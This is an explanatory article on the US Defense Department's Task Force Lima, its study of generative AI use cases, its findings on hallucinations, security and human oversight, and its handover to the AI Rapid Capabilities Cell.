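# Capt. M. Xavier Lugo, Task Force Lima and its handover to the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell

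## What was Task Force Lima, and what was it asked to do?

On 11 December 2024, two months before its time limit, the US Department of Defense closed Task Force Lima, a temporary team that had spent sixteen months studying how the American military might use generative AI. The same day it announced a new unit, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, to act on the team's recommendations. Radha Plumb, who then headed the department's central AI office, told reporters that the department was "officially sunsetting" the task force, according to AFCEA's *DoD Folds Task Force Lima Into a More Permanent AI Cell*. Federal News Network's *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell* reports her explanation that the recommendations had become concrete enough within a year for the department to start carrying them out. She released an executive summary of the final report that day, but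 the department has not released the full report. The public record therefore consists mostly of that summary, official announcements and interviews that the task force's commander, Navy Capt. M. Xavier Lugo, gave during its work.

The department's central AI office was called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) until 13 November 2026, when the department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). President Donald Trump had told federal agencies in September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, points out that the new wording does not mark a technical milestone. The government has also called the Department of Defense the Department of War since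 September 2025, although formally changing the name requires an act of Congress.

### The technology and the two offices

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or other media in response to a request. Large language models are the kind that produces text, and OpenAI made them famous when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Developers train a large language model on an enormous amount of text, adjusting it until it predicts well which words come next. In August 2023, Craig Martell, then the head of CDAO, told the DEF CON hackers' conference that such a model is "just one big statistical model that relies on past context", according to the security news site OODA Loop.

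This kind of training favors plausible text, which can be false. Engineers call invented facts in a model's output hallucinations. In DefenseScoop's *Task Force Lima chief gives first look at DOD’s vision* (2023), Lugo named hallucination as a gap that he wanted companies and universities to help close. He left open whether the remedy would be a better model, other software around the model, or a process for limiting the damage. Omissions can matter as much as invented facts. In Nextgov's *DOD’s generative AI task force looks for ‘blind spots’* (2024), Lugo gave the example of a tool that summarizes an officer's email but misses the one message about a mandatory meeting with the boss. The officer could guard against that by reading every message, but then the summary would save no time.

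A handful of companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. In March 2024, Lugo spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He estimated that building a frontier model cost about half a billion dollars, not counting the cost of keeping it up to date, and saw "no point" in the department competing. The transcript, CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024), is the fullest account he gave of the task force while it was running.

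Buying from those companies creates a security problem. Their products normally run on servers outside the department, so staff who type sensitive information into them send it out of the department's control. One answer is a sandbox, a closed computing environment in which people can try a tool without exposing other systems or data. In DefenseScoop's *Task Force Lima preps new space for generative AI experimentation*, Lugo compared the department to a zoo, with everything outside the Pentagon as the wild and the sandboxes as cages where staff can experiment safely. At CSIS he conceded that users want the newest models, which are outside the department, and that a copy in a sandbox can quickly become outdated.

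Software also needs an authority to operate (ATO), a formal security approval granted by an official, before it may run on a department network. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell*, Plumb described the process as one way the department checks that commercial software meets its cybersecurity requirements and doesn't introduce threats. The process takes time, and Gregory Allen, who hosted the CSIS event and had worked on military AI at the Pentagon, called it "a formidable opponent" for anyone trying to do anything with AI or data there.

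CDAO, the task force's parent office, began work in June 2022 to speed up the department's use of data, analytics and AI, according to OODA Loop. It does no basic research. "We're not here to build models. We're here to operationalize them," Lugo told DefenseScoop, meaning that the office fits models built by others into military work. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), headquartered in Silicon Valley, brings commercial technology into the armed forces. Munoz, in *Pentagon rolls out new AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*, quotes a description of it as "the front door to engaging with companies of all sizes". DIU has no named role in the order that set up Task Force Lima, but it became a partner when CDAO launched the successor cell.

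### The order of August 2023

Lugo agreed with Allen's suggestion at CSIS that ChatGPT had taken the department by surprise. He said that over the following half year, officials realized they hadn't settled whether the military could or should use the technology, what the risks were and how to reduce them, or how the department would buy and maintain such tools. In the early summer of 2023, Lugo received advance notice of a task force and had two months to prepare it, a period he called "phase zero".

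Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the order on 10 August 2023 and gave the task force 18 months. Lugo approved of the limit, because without one "we're going to get into rabbit holes and start studying this problem forever". The 18-month figure comes from him and from press reports, and does not appear in the public text of Hicks's memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of CDAO Generative AI and Large Language Models Task Force* (2023). It may well be in one of the memorandum's attachments, a charter and a governance plan.

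Hicks told the task force to "develop, evaluate, recommend, and monitor" the use of generative AI across the department, and set it five objectives:

1. Accelerate promising generative AI projects, and solutions that several parts of the military could share.
2. Join scattered research and development efforts into one community of practice, a network of people who work on the same problem and exchange what they learn.
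3. Evaluate solutions across doctrine, organization, training, materiel, leadership, personnel, facilities and policy.
4. Drive education and build a culture of responsible use.
5. Coordinate the department's dealings on the subject with other agencies, foreign partners, educational institutions, civil society and industry.

The long string of nouns in the third objective is a standard military checklist. Planners use it because buying a new tool is seldom enough. A unit that receives a chatbot also needs training, and rules about who is responsible for what the chatbot produces. The second objective responded to work already under way in the armed services and the combatant commands, which direct operations in a region or a field such as cyber. They were exploring language models on their own, and Lugo promised in the announcement by CDAO (2023) that the task force would reduce duplication.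 Hicks did not set a number of tools to field or a measure of success. CDAO later organized the final report around the same five objectives, according to its *Task Force Lima Executive Summary*.

The order also did not commit the department to using generative AI at scale. Seven weeks after Hicks signed it, Lugo told DefenseScoop that "our mind is not necessarily made up yet" and that the decision would have to wait for experiments.

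The task force could advise but not make department policy. Hicks wrote that it would "make recommendations for the relevant policy-making bodies to address". Its lessons were to go to a working council on responsible AI, then to a council run by CDAO, and where necessary to the deputy secretary's management group. CDAO's Algorithmic Warfare Directorate chaired the task force and worked with the chief information officer and the offices for policy, research, acquisition and intelligence, all of which kept their existing responsibilities. CDAO's leaders had to approve even the interim guidance that Lugo's team drafted in its first weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *Inside Task Force Lima’s exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases*.

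The services also remained free to set stricter rules than the department as a whole. Lugo therefore saw no reason to try to change the Space Force's decision to temporarily stop its staff from using web-based tools such as ChatGPT in the autumn of 2023, though he knew about it beforehand. "We would not make decisions for anyone," he said after the task force had closed, in GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD Wants to Accelerate GenAI With AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*.

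"Lima" stands for the letter L in the military's spelling alphabet, and the L stood for large language models, the main concern during phase zero. By the time Hicks signed the order, the scope had widened to generative AI of every kind, including images and other media, but the name stayed the same. Most of the proposals that reached the task force still concerned language models.

### Learn, accelerate, guide

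Lugo divided the work into three parts, which he called learn, accelerate and guide. In November 2023 he described them as phases, each feeding the next. By March 2024 he was calling them lines of effort and running them at the same time.

To learn how the department wanted to use generative AI, Task Force Lima took an inventory. Staff anywhere in the department could submit use cases, or specific tasks for generative AI, through an online portal, and Lugo's team sorted them by the underlying capability requested. To find out what was available, the team held a "challenge day" for companies and universities in September 2023, which nearly 250 people attended, and received more than 120 replies to a public request for information. Lugo said at CSIS that the department was now only a week or two behind developments in industry. This was his own estimate of how current officials' knowledge was,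 and it did not cover whether the latest tools were available on military networks.

Accelerating meant helping projects that lacked only money, a license or a safe place to run. The main product was to be a set of sandboxes. In February 2024, GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Generative AI Task Force Releasing New Exploration Tool Soon* reported that Lugo expected the first within 30 days and said people asked him about it "at least twice a day". After the CSIS event in late March, he told DefenseScoop only that it was coming "soon". The work depended on money from a budget that Congress had just passed, and he warned of a delay before his office could spend it.

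Meanwhile the task force used the Global Information Dominance Experiments, or GIDE, in which CDAO brought military staff together about every 90 days to try new data and AI tools. In the ninth, in March 2024, participants had a short time to recommend how to move supplies. Some had a generative AI tool that showed its sources so they could check for hallucinations, and others worked without it. Air Force Col. Matthew Strohmeyer, who ran the series, said at CSIS that such tools had shown promise for finding information and writing first drafts. He gave no scores for the two groups, so the size of any advantage is unknown.

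The guiding work was to turn all this into documents: risk assessments, ways to reduce the risks, test methods, cybersecurity papers and recommendations on handling classified information. CDAO's leaders also wanted a way to decide whether a model was good enough for a given job. Lugo planned an acceptability criterion, which would state how well a task such as summarizing has to be done, and a maturity model, which would rate how well a particular AI model does it. He compared this to self-driving cars, which need different levels of maturity for different road conditions. The finished documents would go to the CDAO council, which would decide what became policy.

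Lugo also had to find someone to take over any remaining work. Cybersecurity papers, for instance, might go to the chief information officer if that office could take them on. He told DefenseScoop in spring 2024 that he would not declare the mission complete until his team had finished or handed over every task, and that it was too soon to know whether the department would need a permanent body.

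### The commander and his team

Lugo came to AI through logistics. By 2023 he had served 28 years in the Navy and had long experience in its Supply Corps. Mitchell's *Capt. M. Xavier Lugo* describes him as a mechanical engineer by degree who had written code since high school. He later studied operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocating resources, at the Naval Postgraduate School. In his last post before AI, he worked on combining more than 200 old Navy logistics software systems into newer ones. He then joined the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon's earlier AI office, about 30 days before it became part of CDAO. Allen said at CSIS that this route is common because operations researchers do much of the armed services' data analysis.

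By March 2024, Lugo also headed a CDAO division that supplied shared services, such as data labeling, to military offices building their own AI systems. That division's budget covered the sandboxes.

His core team had roughly 15 people in November 2023. Close to 500 contacts across the department also worked with the task force as a secondary duty. Their commitment varied, and Lugo joked that some were "watching from the bleachers" while others begged to be put in the game. By the end he counted a community of more than 800. That figure includes members from universities and companies, so the department's own network did not necessarily grow by 300.

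At a press briefing on 2 November 2023, Hicks presented the strategy described in the Department of Defense's *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy*. She said that most commercial systems based on large language models "aren't yet technically mature enough to comply with our DOD ethical ...". The department required that compliance for responsible operational use. With human oversight, she thought, the technology could already help to debug software, speed up battle damage assessments and summarize documents in a way that readers could verify. Some parts of the department had adapted existing models to specific tasks using their own data. Hicks thought these might make fewer factual errors than the public tools, partly because their builders could design them to cite sources. A few had become part of people's regular work, though she considered it premature to call most of them operational.

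## What did the task force find and recommend?

Task Force Lima concluded that generative AI could help with many kinds of military and office work, but the department lacked the computing power, skilled people and suitable rules to deploy it widely. It recommended more pilots (limited trials with real users) and changes to help the best ones grow. Most of the evidence behind these conclusions is not public.

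### The use cases

The task force's inventory of use cases grew during its first months. CDAO's *Task Force Lima 101* (2023), a briefing for companies, put the total at 184 on 30 November 2023. In March 2024 Lugo told the CSIS audience that the total was close to 230. Some entries came from junior enlisted troops (E-3s) and others from Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces. DefenseScoop reported that in December 2024 Plumb spoke of "hundreds of AI workflows and tasks".

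These totals show the level of interest but not how many tools worked, and some entries were only ideas. Lugo also pointed out that people could propose only the uses they knew enough to imagine, so he expected to publish some others himself. In February 2024, Nextgov reported his estimate that about 60% of requests were only for a chatbot.

By the end, the task force had sorted the use cases into 15 areas of work, eight in warfighting and seven in what the department calls enterprise management, meaning the running of a very large organization. CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*, the official page on the successor unit, lists them:

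| Warfighting | Enterprise management |
|---|---|
| Command and control, and decision support | Financial systems |
| Operational planning | Human resources |
| Logistics | Enterprise logistics and supply chain |
| Weapons development and testing | Health care information management |
| Uncrewed and autonomous systems | Legal analysis and compliance |
| Intelligence activities | Procurement processes |
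| Information operations | Software development and cybersecurity |
| Cyber operations | |

CDAO has not published the number of use cases in each area, so the list does not show where demand was greatest. Tasks listed under warfighting are not necessarily dangerous. Lugo had said in September 2023 that he would emphasize low-risk uses, and military planners spend much of their day reading and drafting.

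The task force's briefing for companies gives the example of an officer at a combatant command who has to update an operations plan, whose many annexes and appendices take a long time to review by hand. The planning group scans the documents and feeds the text to a language model. A logistics officer then repeatedly questions the model about fuel consumption and gets answers that cite the source documents. The briefing warns that the output may contradict military doctrine or misinterpret the data, and that users may assume the model is an authority on the subject. The main remedy is for human experts to check the output closely. The briefing offers this example as an illustration and includes no results from a trial.

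Other cases were more modest. One human resources project would let staff ask questions about the department's many policies and publications instead of searching through them. Lugo often mentioned chaplains who wanted help writing sermons, and he did not object to their using a public tool.

*Use Cases for Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a set of slides from the Pentagon's acquisition and sustainment office (OUSD A&S), describes a small prototype built by its staff. The tool was meant to let managers ask in plain English for information such as the latest budget data on a weapons program. Staff took Google's T5 language model and trained it to turn such requests into database queries, using examples made by inserting program names into templates. The only result in the slides is a loss, a measure of prediction error, of 0.088. It does not show how often the tool would fetch the right figures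 if a manager phrased a question differently from the templates.

### The supply-planning test

The March 2024 GIDE comparison of supply planning with and without generative AI is the closest thing to a public controlled test of these tools. The participants came from several combatant commands and did this kind of planning professionally. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tested generative AI to draft supply plans*, the work involves finding out what units need and who has it, choosing among planes, ships, trains and trucks, and checking that the ports and roads on the way are still usable.

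Strohmeyer called the test single-blind, which meant, according to Breaking Defense, that the people who assessed the plans did not know which team had used AI. Their opinions of AI were therefore less likely to affect their judgment. But the planners knew whether they were using AI, and people with a new tool may try harder.

When Allen asked for the results, Strohmeyer answered in general terms. He said the technology was "proving to have a lot of value" for certain uses, and was neither a panacea nor a "Pandora's box of evil". As an example of finding information, he said a tool asked to look for new changes to the roads in an area could identify them in large amounts of open-source material. He also described using the technology to write first drafts of the reports that keep commanders informed, which take a command's staff hundreds of hours. People would then edit the drafts.

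Both examples came from GIDE work in general, so they are not findings of the supply test. Strohmeyer gave no figures and did not say how many people took part in that test. His team was still going through the feedback.

### The four findings

CDAO set out four main findings in the executive summary. It reported "widespread opportunities" in operations and administration, but wrote that the department would have to experiment to realize them. Units running pilots were discovering new uses as well as technical and policy problems. They had particular trouble expanding from a small group of users to a large one.

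CDAO also found that the technology's limits made some uses risky, although those limits were changing quickly. It listed hallucinations, security vulnerabilities, a lack of explainability (nobody can reliably trace why a model gave a particular answer) and poor testing methods. It wrote that leaders should use generative AI only where it suits the job well, and that users should understand its limits before relying on it where safety or security is at stake.

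*Maturity Model Opening Remarks* (Streilein, 2024) describes a CDAO experiment that illustrates the trouble with testing. CDAO tried SelfCheckGPT, an automatic check for hallucinations that asks a model the same question several times and compares the answers, on the theory that invented facts tend to vary. Experts rated the same answers for accuracy, and their ratings had almost no relationship with the results of one version of the check and none with those of another. Streilein, then CDAO's chief technology officer, noted that other researchers had found the method promising, so it may work better for some tasks. But an office that relied on it without expert review, which is slow, could easily approve a bad tool.

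Checking also determines whether a tool is worth using at all. Blair Johnson of the Georgia Tech Research Institute presented a simple model of this in the same set of slides. Suppose a person checks each answer and asks again until one is acceptable. If the chance that an answer is acceptable is *p*, the person needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so the tool speeds up the work by a factor of

*p* × (time to do the task by hand) ÷ (time to generate an answer + time to check it).

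Johnson estimated that a short computer script takes five minutes to write by hand, three seconds to generate and 30 seconds to check. The tool is then up to nine times as fast, and it saves time as long as the user can accept more than about one answer in nine. A summary of ten pages takes 45 minutes to write by hand and 30 minutes to check, so even a perfect tool would be only about 1.5 times as fast. A tool would slow people down if less than two-thirds of its summaries were acceptable. Picking out the names and other key items in a case note takes 34 seconds, and so does checking someone else's list, so the tool can only make that task slower.

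These numbers came from a few fairly skilled people, and Johnson expected less skilled users to gain more. The model also leaves out the harm from errors a checker misses. Still, it helps explain why a department with hundreds of proposed uses could not simply decide whether generative AI was ready.

The task force also found that progress depended on people and computing power. CDAO wrote that many pilots existed because of "visionary leaders with deep technical knowledge" who could work with commercial developers. This arrangement is fragile because military officers change jobs every couple of years. Even the most advanced pilots were short of computing power, and CDAO called its high cost a significant barrier. At least one related office is still short of staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office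 overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026.

Finally, CDAO found that the department's rules did not suit the technology. The purchasing process was designed for hardware, such as ships and radars, that can stay in service for decades after passing its tests. But a company may replace an AI model within months, and the department then has to test the new version. CDAO wrote that cybersecurity concerns were also changing faster than the process for approving software on military networks.

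### The three recommendations

CDAO's first recommendation was to keep running pilot projects quickly. It wanted the projects to have better access to computing power and to companies' technical experts, with testers working inside each team. It also wanted plain-language guidance for users and licenses that would let the department run frontier models on its own systems.

Another request was for provisional authorizations covering language models at the main cloud providers, to avoid repeated security reviews. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the department's network infrastructure, reviews a company's cloud service and grants the provisional authorization. Defense Daily's *DISA Approves 23 Cloud Service Offerings* explains that an office that wants the service can then build on that review when it grants its own authority to operate. For example, the agency approved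 Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, for sensitive but unclassified data in September 2024 and for secret data in February 2025, according to Microsoft (2025). The September approval came before CDAO published its recommendations, so the recommendations can't have been its only cause.

The second recommendation was to work with industry and universities. CDAO reasoned that companies were already reducing hallucinations and other faults, so the department should buy their products and save its own research money for military tasks that commercial products could not handle. This recommendation fits Lugo's view that competing to build frontier models was pointless. The approach also leaves the department dependent on a few suppliers, a drawback CDAO did not discuss in the summary.

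The third was to make it easier for the best pilots to scale, by simplifying policies, teaching more of the force about AI and acquiring more computing power. CDAO added that the department would have to tell suppliers how much classified cloud computing it expected to need, and how much equipment it wanted on its premises. Companies need time to build secure data centers, and are unlikely to build them without some idea of the demand.

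### Secrets, spills and approvals

Some of the department's problems with generative AI arise only in organizations that keep secrets. One is classification by aggregation, in which facts that are harmless separately become secret when combined. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) allowed officials to classify such a compilation if it reveals a connection that the separate items do not, and if that connection itself meets the standard for secrecy. A report from Wharton's Mack Institute gives the example of a satellite image of a field, which may need no protection until someone adds the date, time, location and the satellite's orbit.

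In DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* (2024), Lugo described how someone might combine small pieces of information to learn where a unit was going to be, and when. People could always do this by hand, but a language model can do it much faster and with far more material. Maintenance manuals could pose a similar risk. Lugo said he was theorizing and could not officially call it a problem yet. He also said that what looks like a secret in a model's output might be a hallucination. Staff at the acquisition office proposed to investigate by asking public chatbots about a sample of American weapons and seeing what they could piece together.

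Lugo told DefenseScoop that he had to produce a classification guide for language models before he could declare his mission complete. CDAO does not mention a finished guide in the executive summary. It lists aggregation among the subjects that need further research.

Data spills, in which staff type sensitive information into a public chatbot, are a more ordinary danger. The acquisition office's staff assumed that public systems save every question. The task force had already reminded people in its interim guidance that existing rules on handling information applied to the new tools. CDAO now also recommended giving them a safer alternative by expanding the Air Force's NIPRGPT and the Army's CamoGPT, two experimental chatbots on military systems. People use public chatbots because they find them useful, and a ban alone does not address that.

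To speed up approvals, CDAO proposed maintaining a dashboard of language model platforms that had an authority to operate on the department's networks or an interim authorization to test. The dashboard is not public, but the department keeps a similar list of cloud services. Cyber Exchange's *Current Cloud Service Providers 2025* (2025) lists a version of Microsoft Azure with a provisional authorization and an identity service from Lastwall with permission only for testing. With such a list for language models, a command could find a tool that another office had already reviewed. The command might still need its own approval, so CDAO also wanted authorizations that the whole department would accept. It also suggested using generative AI to make the approval process more efficient.

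### Closing the task force

CDAO proposed to end Task Force Lima as an independent unit and continue its work through eight tasks. It described this as a "federation" of the work across offices, but it named itself as the lead for all eight. The other offices had supporting roles:

| Task | Supporting offices |
|---|---|
| Develop places and exercises for experiments and pilots | DIU, combatant commands |
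| Follow new generative AI and testing methods, and adopt useful ones | Operational test and evaluation |
| Help to write security standards with other agencies, and find affordable solutions for small vendors | Chief information officer, acquisition and sustainment, policy, intelligence and security |
| Research classification and security problems, and expand secured chatbots | Chief information officer, intelligence and security |
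| Write and fund a strategy for acquiring generative AI | DIU, chief information officer |
| Develop consistent guidelines and policies | Policy |
| Make approvals faster, update cyber risk policies and maintain the dashboard | Chief information officer |
| Share knowledge and keep the community of practice going | Army, Navy and Air Force departments |

Lugo had earlier suggested that the chief information officer might take over the cybersecurity papers, but under the final plan CDAO stays in charge of them with that office's help. The list has no deadlines, budgets or measures of success, so outsiders have little to judge progress by. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon launches new generative AI ‘cell’ with $100M for pilots, experiments* (2024) pointed out that an acquisition strategy would be especially hard to settle just before a change of president.

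### The unpublished report

The executive summary contains no pilot results, error rates or costs, and it omits the number of use cases and the outcome of the supply-planning test. Readers learn that hallucinations limit what the department can do with generative AI, but not how often they occurred in any military task. They also can't compare what a pilot saved with what its computing power cost. Some of this information may be in the full report, and the task force may never have measured some of it.

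In July 2024, Plumb said that the report was in its "final stages" and due in August, according to DiNardo's *Task Force Lima report on generative AI nears 'final stages'* (2024). Breaking Defense inferred from her later remarks that the task force submitted its recommendations in August. According to DefenseScoop's *Questions on DOD's plans for generative AI swirl* (2024), Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm the report's status in the autumn. They said only that CDAO was reviewing the findings in light of President Joe Biden's new national security memorandum on AI, and promised details by the end of the year. The executive summary came out in December, and in July 2026 it was still the only part of the report on CDAO's website.

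## What lessons did Lugo draw?

After the task force closed, Lugo told GovCIO Media & Research that its biggest lesson was to keep a human in the loop. He said generative AI was not "fire and forget" technology, a term for missiles that guide themselves to the target after launch. He wanted people "both in and on the loop in whatever workflow we're doing". The undated article mentions that Plumb had left office at the start of the new administration, so it came out after 20 January 2025.

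The interview appears to be his last public account of the task force. Between August and late October 2024, Pentagon spokespeople did not grant DefenseScoop's requests to speak to him. By August 2025 he had retired from the Navy and become a director at the consulting firm Guidehouse, according to the firm (Guidehouse, 2025). He gave most of the reasoning behind his lessons while still in command.

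### People in and on the loop

Lugo did not define "in the loop" or "on the loop." In common military usage, a person in the loop must approve each action before it takes effect, while a person on the loop supervises as the system acts by itself and can stop it.

A command's staff could use an AI tool to help write the report it prepares for its commander every morning. With an officer in the loop, the tool writes a draft, and the officer checks it before releasing it. With an officer on the loop, the tool updates the report through the night while the officer watches and corrects what looks wrong. The second approach saves more work, but the commander may read a mistake before anyone catches it. By asking for both, Lugo may have meant that someone should check each product and someone should also monitor how well the tool performs over time.

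He had held this view from the start. In his first interview with DefenseScoop, seven weeks after Hicks signed the order, he said that "we've got to have the humans on top of it all the time". He used the missile comparison at GovLoop's *AI in Action*, an event for government employees on 24 July 2024. There he added that the person in the loop should ideally be an expert in the subject, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. He also limited the claim to the technology "at its current state", which he didn't do in his remarks in GovCIO. The task force's work may have made him more certain, but he didn't attribute the lesson to any pilot's results.

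In the GovCIO interview he also named hallucinations, false negatives and gaps in infrastructure as problems that the task force had tried to tackle. A false negative is a failure to report something that is there, like the email about a mandatory meeting that a summary leaves out. Such omissions are harder to catch than hallucinations, because a reader can check a suspicious claim against the source but has to go back through the source to find what is missing.

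### The interim guidance and the Space Force pause

Lugo's team included the duty to check in its first product, the interim guidance. He told the CSIS audience that the team took this on "within 30 days of establishment", or by about 9 September 2023. But in the interview that DefenseScoop published on 27 September, he was still promising to issue the guidance "soon". The team may have finished a draft in 30 days and then waited for approval.

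The department kept its interim guidance on generative AI internal, but Lugo described the main points publicly and a CDAO spokesperson summarized them for DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance 'delves into the risks' of generative AI*. Both said that existing rules still applied and that people remained accountable for what they did with the tools. Lugo told the CSIS audience that staff could not blame Google or OpenAI for a bad report: "You are the author." A commander who relied on the report would have to answer for the decision.

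The spokesperson said each part of the department was to write down the risks of a particular use, justify the ones it accepted and plan how to reduce the others. Staff could not enter classified or controlled unclassified information, such as health data, into public tools. Anything they did enter needed approval for public release. They were to cross-check the output, and the guidance encouraged them to label documents made with AI's help.

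Lugo had a technical reason for the limits on input. He told DefenseScoop that people were still learning how vulnerable the models were to reverse engineering. A user might extract information from a model's training data, or from what other people had typed into it. He still thought public tools could be useful for writing first drafts of documents unrelated to operations.

He described the guidance as setting "hard left" and "hard right" limits, a phrase from the firing range, where such limits mark the area into which a soldier may shoot. The armed services could set tighter limits, and the Space Force did. In a memo of 29 September 2023, Lisa Costa, its chief technology and innovation officer, barred its members from using government data in generative AI tools without official approval, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology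 With Temporary Ban*. She cited "data aggregation risks", KSL's *US Space Force pauses use of AI tools like ChatGPT* reported. Costa also wrote that the technology would "undoubtedly revolutionize our workforce". A Space Force spokesperson called the measure a temporary pause and said that specific guidance might follow within 30 days.

Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force department's former chief software officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the ban would create more risk by pushing Guardians to use chatbots on their personal devices. He said about 500 Guardians had used Ask Sage, a generative AI tool for government work, over the previous six months without a reported security incident. Chaillan had designed Ask Sage, so he had a stake in the matter, but CDAO later accepted much the same reasoning when it recommended giving staff secure chatbots to keep them away from public ones.

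The interim guidance also favored written risk assessments over outright bans. But Lugo's team let each service set stricter rules, which allowed the Space Force to impose the kind of ban the guidance discouraged. Lugo defended this as each service's right. As a result, two officers doing the same job in different services could face different rules.

### Matching the model to the task

Lugo wanted to compare a model's maturity with an acceptability criterion for each task, because he did not think every use needed the same standard. He gave DefenseScoop a comparison with self-driving cars, in which the road conditions represent the criterion. A car that drives well on a dry highway may not be ready for a city street in the snow.

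The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose tests show that a model leaves out 2% of the important items when it summarizes documents. An office uses it to write a weekly digest of public news about shipbuilding, and each week's news has about ten important items. The model will leave one out roughly every five weeks. An omission hurts nobody, and the staff will probably hear the news some other way, so the office sets its criterion at 5% and accepts the tool.

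Now suppose a logistics unit wants the same model to summarize 50 warnings about a convoy's route every night. At the same rate, it would omit one warning a night. If the unit allowed only one omission in 10,000, or about one every 200 nights, the model would fail by a wide margin. The unit could wait for a better model or change the task, for example by having the model sort the warnings by road without shortening them, so that an officer could read them all.

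Such a strict criterion is very difficult to test. To show with 95% confidence that a model omits fewer than one warning in 10,000, testers would need to check about 30,000 warnings and find no omissions. They would also need people to identify the important items, and would have to repeat the work when the supplier replaced the model. CDAO's poor results with an automatic check for hallucinations suggest that automating this work would be difficult.

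Lugo doubted that reliable scores would come. MeriTalk reported him saying in July 2024 that there was no concrete way to measure how biased a model was, and that "I don't know that we'll get to a percentage of confidence". He suggested treating the output as a commander treats a report from a second lieutenant, the most junior kind of officer, in a dangerous situation. The commander uses the report but bears in mind who wrote it. This is sensible advice for someone who has to decide today, but it doesn't replace the scores that his scheme needed. The comparison also makes the tools seem a little easier to check than they are, because a commander can ask a lieutenant how he knows something, but nobody can reliably trace why a model gave its answer.

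### The wild, the zoo and the cages

Lugo cared as much about where a tool ran as about how well it worked. He mostly wanted military staff to use tools that could run entirely inside the department or one of its sandboxes. This was necessary on the more highly classified networks, because tools there cannot connect to the outside.

The cages also made experiments more useful, because staff could work with real military data. Lugo told DefenseScoop that the Air Force had connected its aircraft data so that a maintainer could ask how a particular pump had performed last week. A public chatbot could not answer that question without the data, which no one should give it. During GIDE, Strohmeyer's team used some tools on protected unclassified systems and others on classified networks, where they had access to classified information.

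The drawback was that the newest models were outside the department, and copies kept inside it could become outdated. Lugo had no solution of his own and challenged companies to find one.

Companies have since partly addressed this problem by making government versions of their products. The department opened its GenAI.mil website in December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government, and OpenAI announced a custom ChatGPT for the site in February 2026, according to SIGNAL Media (2026). A version that the supplier maintains should go out of date more slowly than a copy that the department has to update itself, though it may still lag behind the public version.

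### Buying models and learning to use them

During the task force's first months, Lugo came to believe that the department should not build its own foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular jobs. In September 2023 he said that the department had "not decided whether we're going to build DOD-specific models". By March 2024 he had decided against it. He told the CSIS audience that six months earlier everybody had expected each organization to have its own large language model, an approach he now called "cost inefficient" and unsustainable.

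The half-billion-dollar price was only part of his case, since the department would also have to keep paying to update the model. He was open to cheaper customization, such as fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on material from one field. He also did not rule out small models built for a single purpose. He expected the whole department to end up sharing a set of solutions.

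Because the department was buying finished products, it had to find out for itself where they failed. Lugo told a CDAO symposium in February 2024 that using the technology was "the only way that we're going to learn the limits", according to Nextgov. His team set guardrails and otherwise encouraged people to experiment freely. CDAO kept the idea in its plans for the work after the task force, which include guidance on low-risk experiments and rewards for leaders who start responsible pilots.

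Users learn most from practice when they can see the tool's mistakes. A programmer soon learns which requests produce code that does not run. An officer who reads email summaries but never opens the emails won't learn what the summaries leave out until an omission causes trouble. Months of apparently good summaries may make the officer less careful.

### Will people keep checking?

In the executive summary, CDAO wrote mainly about computing power, skilled people and rules. It urged users to understand a tool's limits but did not say who should check the output or how, and it did not use the phrase "human in the loop".

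Lugo's account is mostly about how to use a tool safely, while CDAO's is mostly about what the department needed to use such tools widely. But they conflict in practice. If every important output needs an expert to check it, wider use requires more of the experts' time, and CDAO had found that skilled people were already scarce.

A more serious objection is that people stop checking properly once they trust a tool. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without looking for evidence against it. The share of outputs that still contain an error after review is

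*e* × (1 − *c*),

where *e* is the share that contain an error to begin with and *c* is the share of those errors that reviewers catch. Suppose that a tool makes a serious error in ten summaries out of 100 and that careful reviewers catch nine of them. One gets through. A better model then makes only four errors, but the reviewers have relaxed and catch half. Two now get through, so the better tool has made the final product worse. These numbers are invented too, and neither Lugo nor CDAO has published any measurement of how many errors military reviewers catch.

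A busy staff officer will also be strongly tempted to skip the check. By Blair Johnson's estimates, checking a ten-page summary takes half an hour, which is nearly all the work that remains once a tool has written it.

Several parts of Lugo's advice help people catch errors. "Don't be scared, be skeptical," he told the audience in July 2024. He had evidently been saying this since at least April, because the show notes for a podcast that month, Defense Mavericks' *Task Force Lima's Mission and Challenges with Captain Manuel Xavier Lugo* (2024), list a segment with almost the same title. An expert is more likely than a novice to spot a wrong answer, and personal accountability gives people a reason to check. The tool in the GIDE supply test showed its sources, which makes checking quicker. With the labels that the interim guidance encouraged, readers would at least know when to be suspicious.

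But holding an officer accountable doesn't give them the extra half hour. A general instruction to be skeptical is also hard to follow on the hundredth summary when the first 99 looked fine. A unit could measure how well its people check summaries by planting errors in some of them and counting how many they catch. Neither the public descriptions of the interim guidance nor the executive summary mentions such a test.

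Some of the uses Lugo looked forward to would make checking even harder. He told the February 2024 symposium that his team was studying how the technology could work in the background "without the humans even knowing that it's there". Users who don't know it is there cannot be skeptical of it. He was most excited about talking to machines, such as a fighter pilot telling a cockpit display what to show instead of working through its menus. A pilot in flight has far less time to check the result than an officer editing a report.

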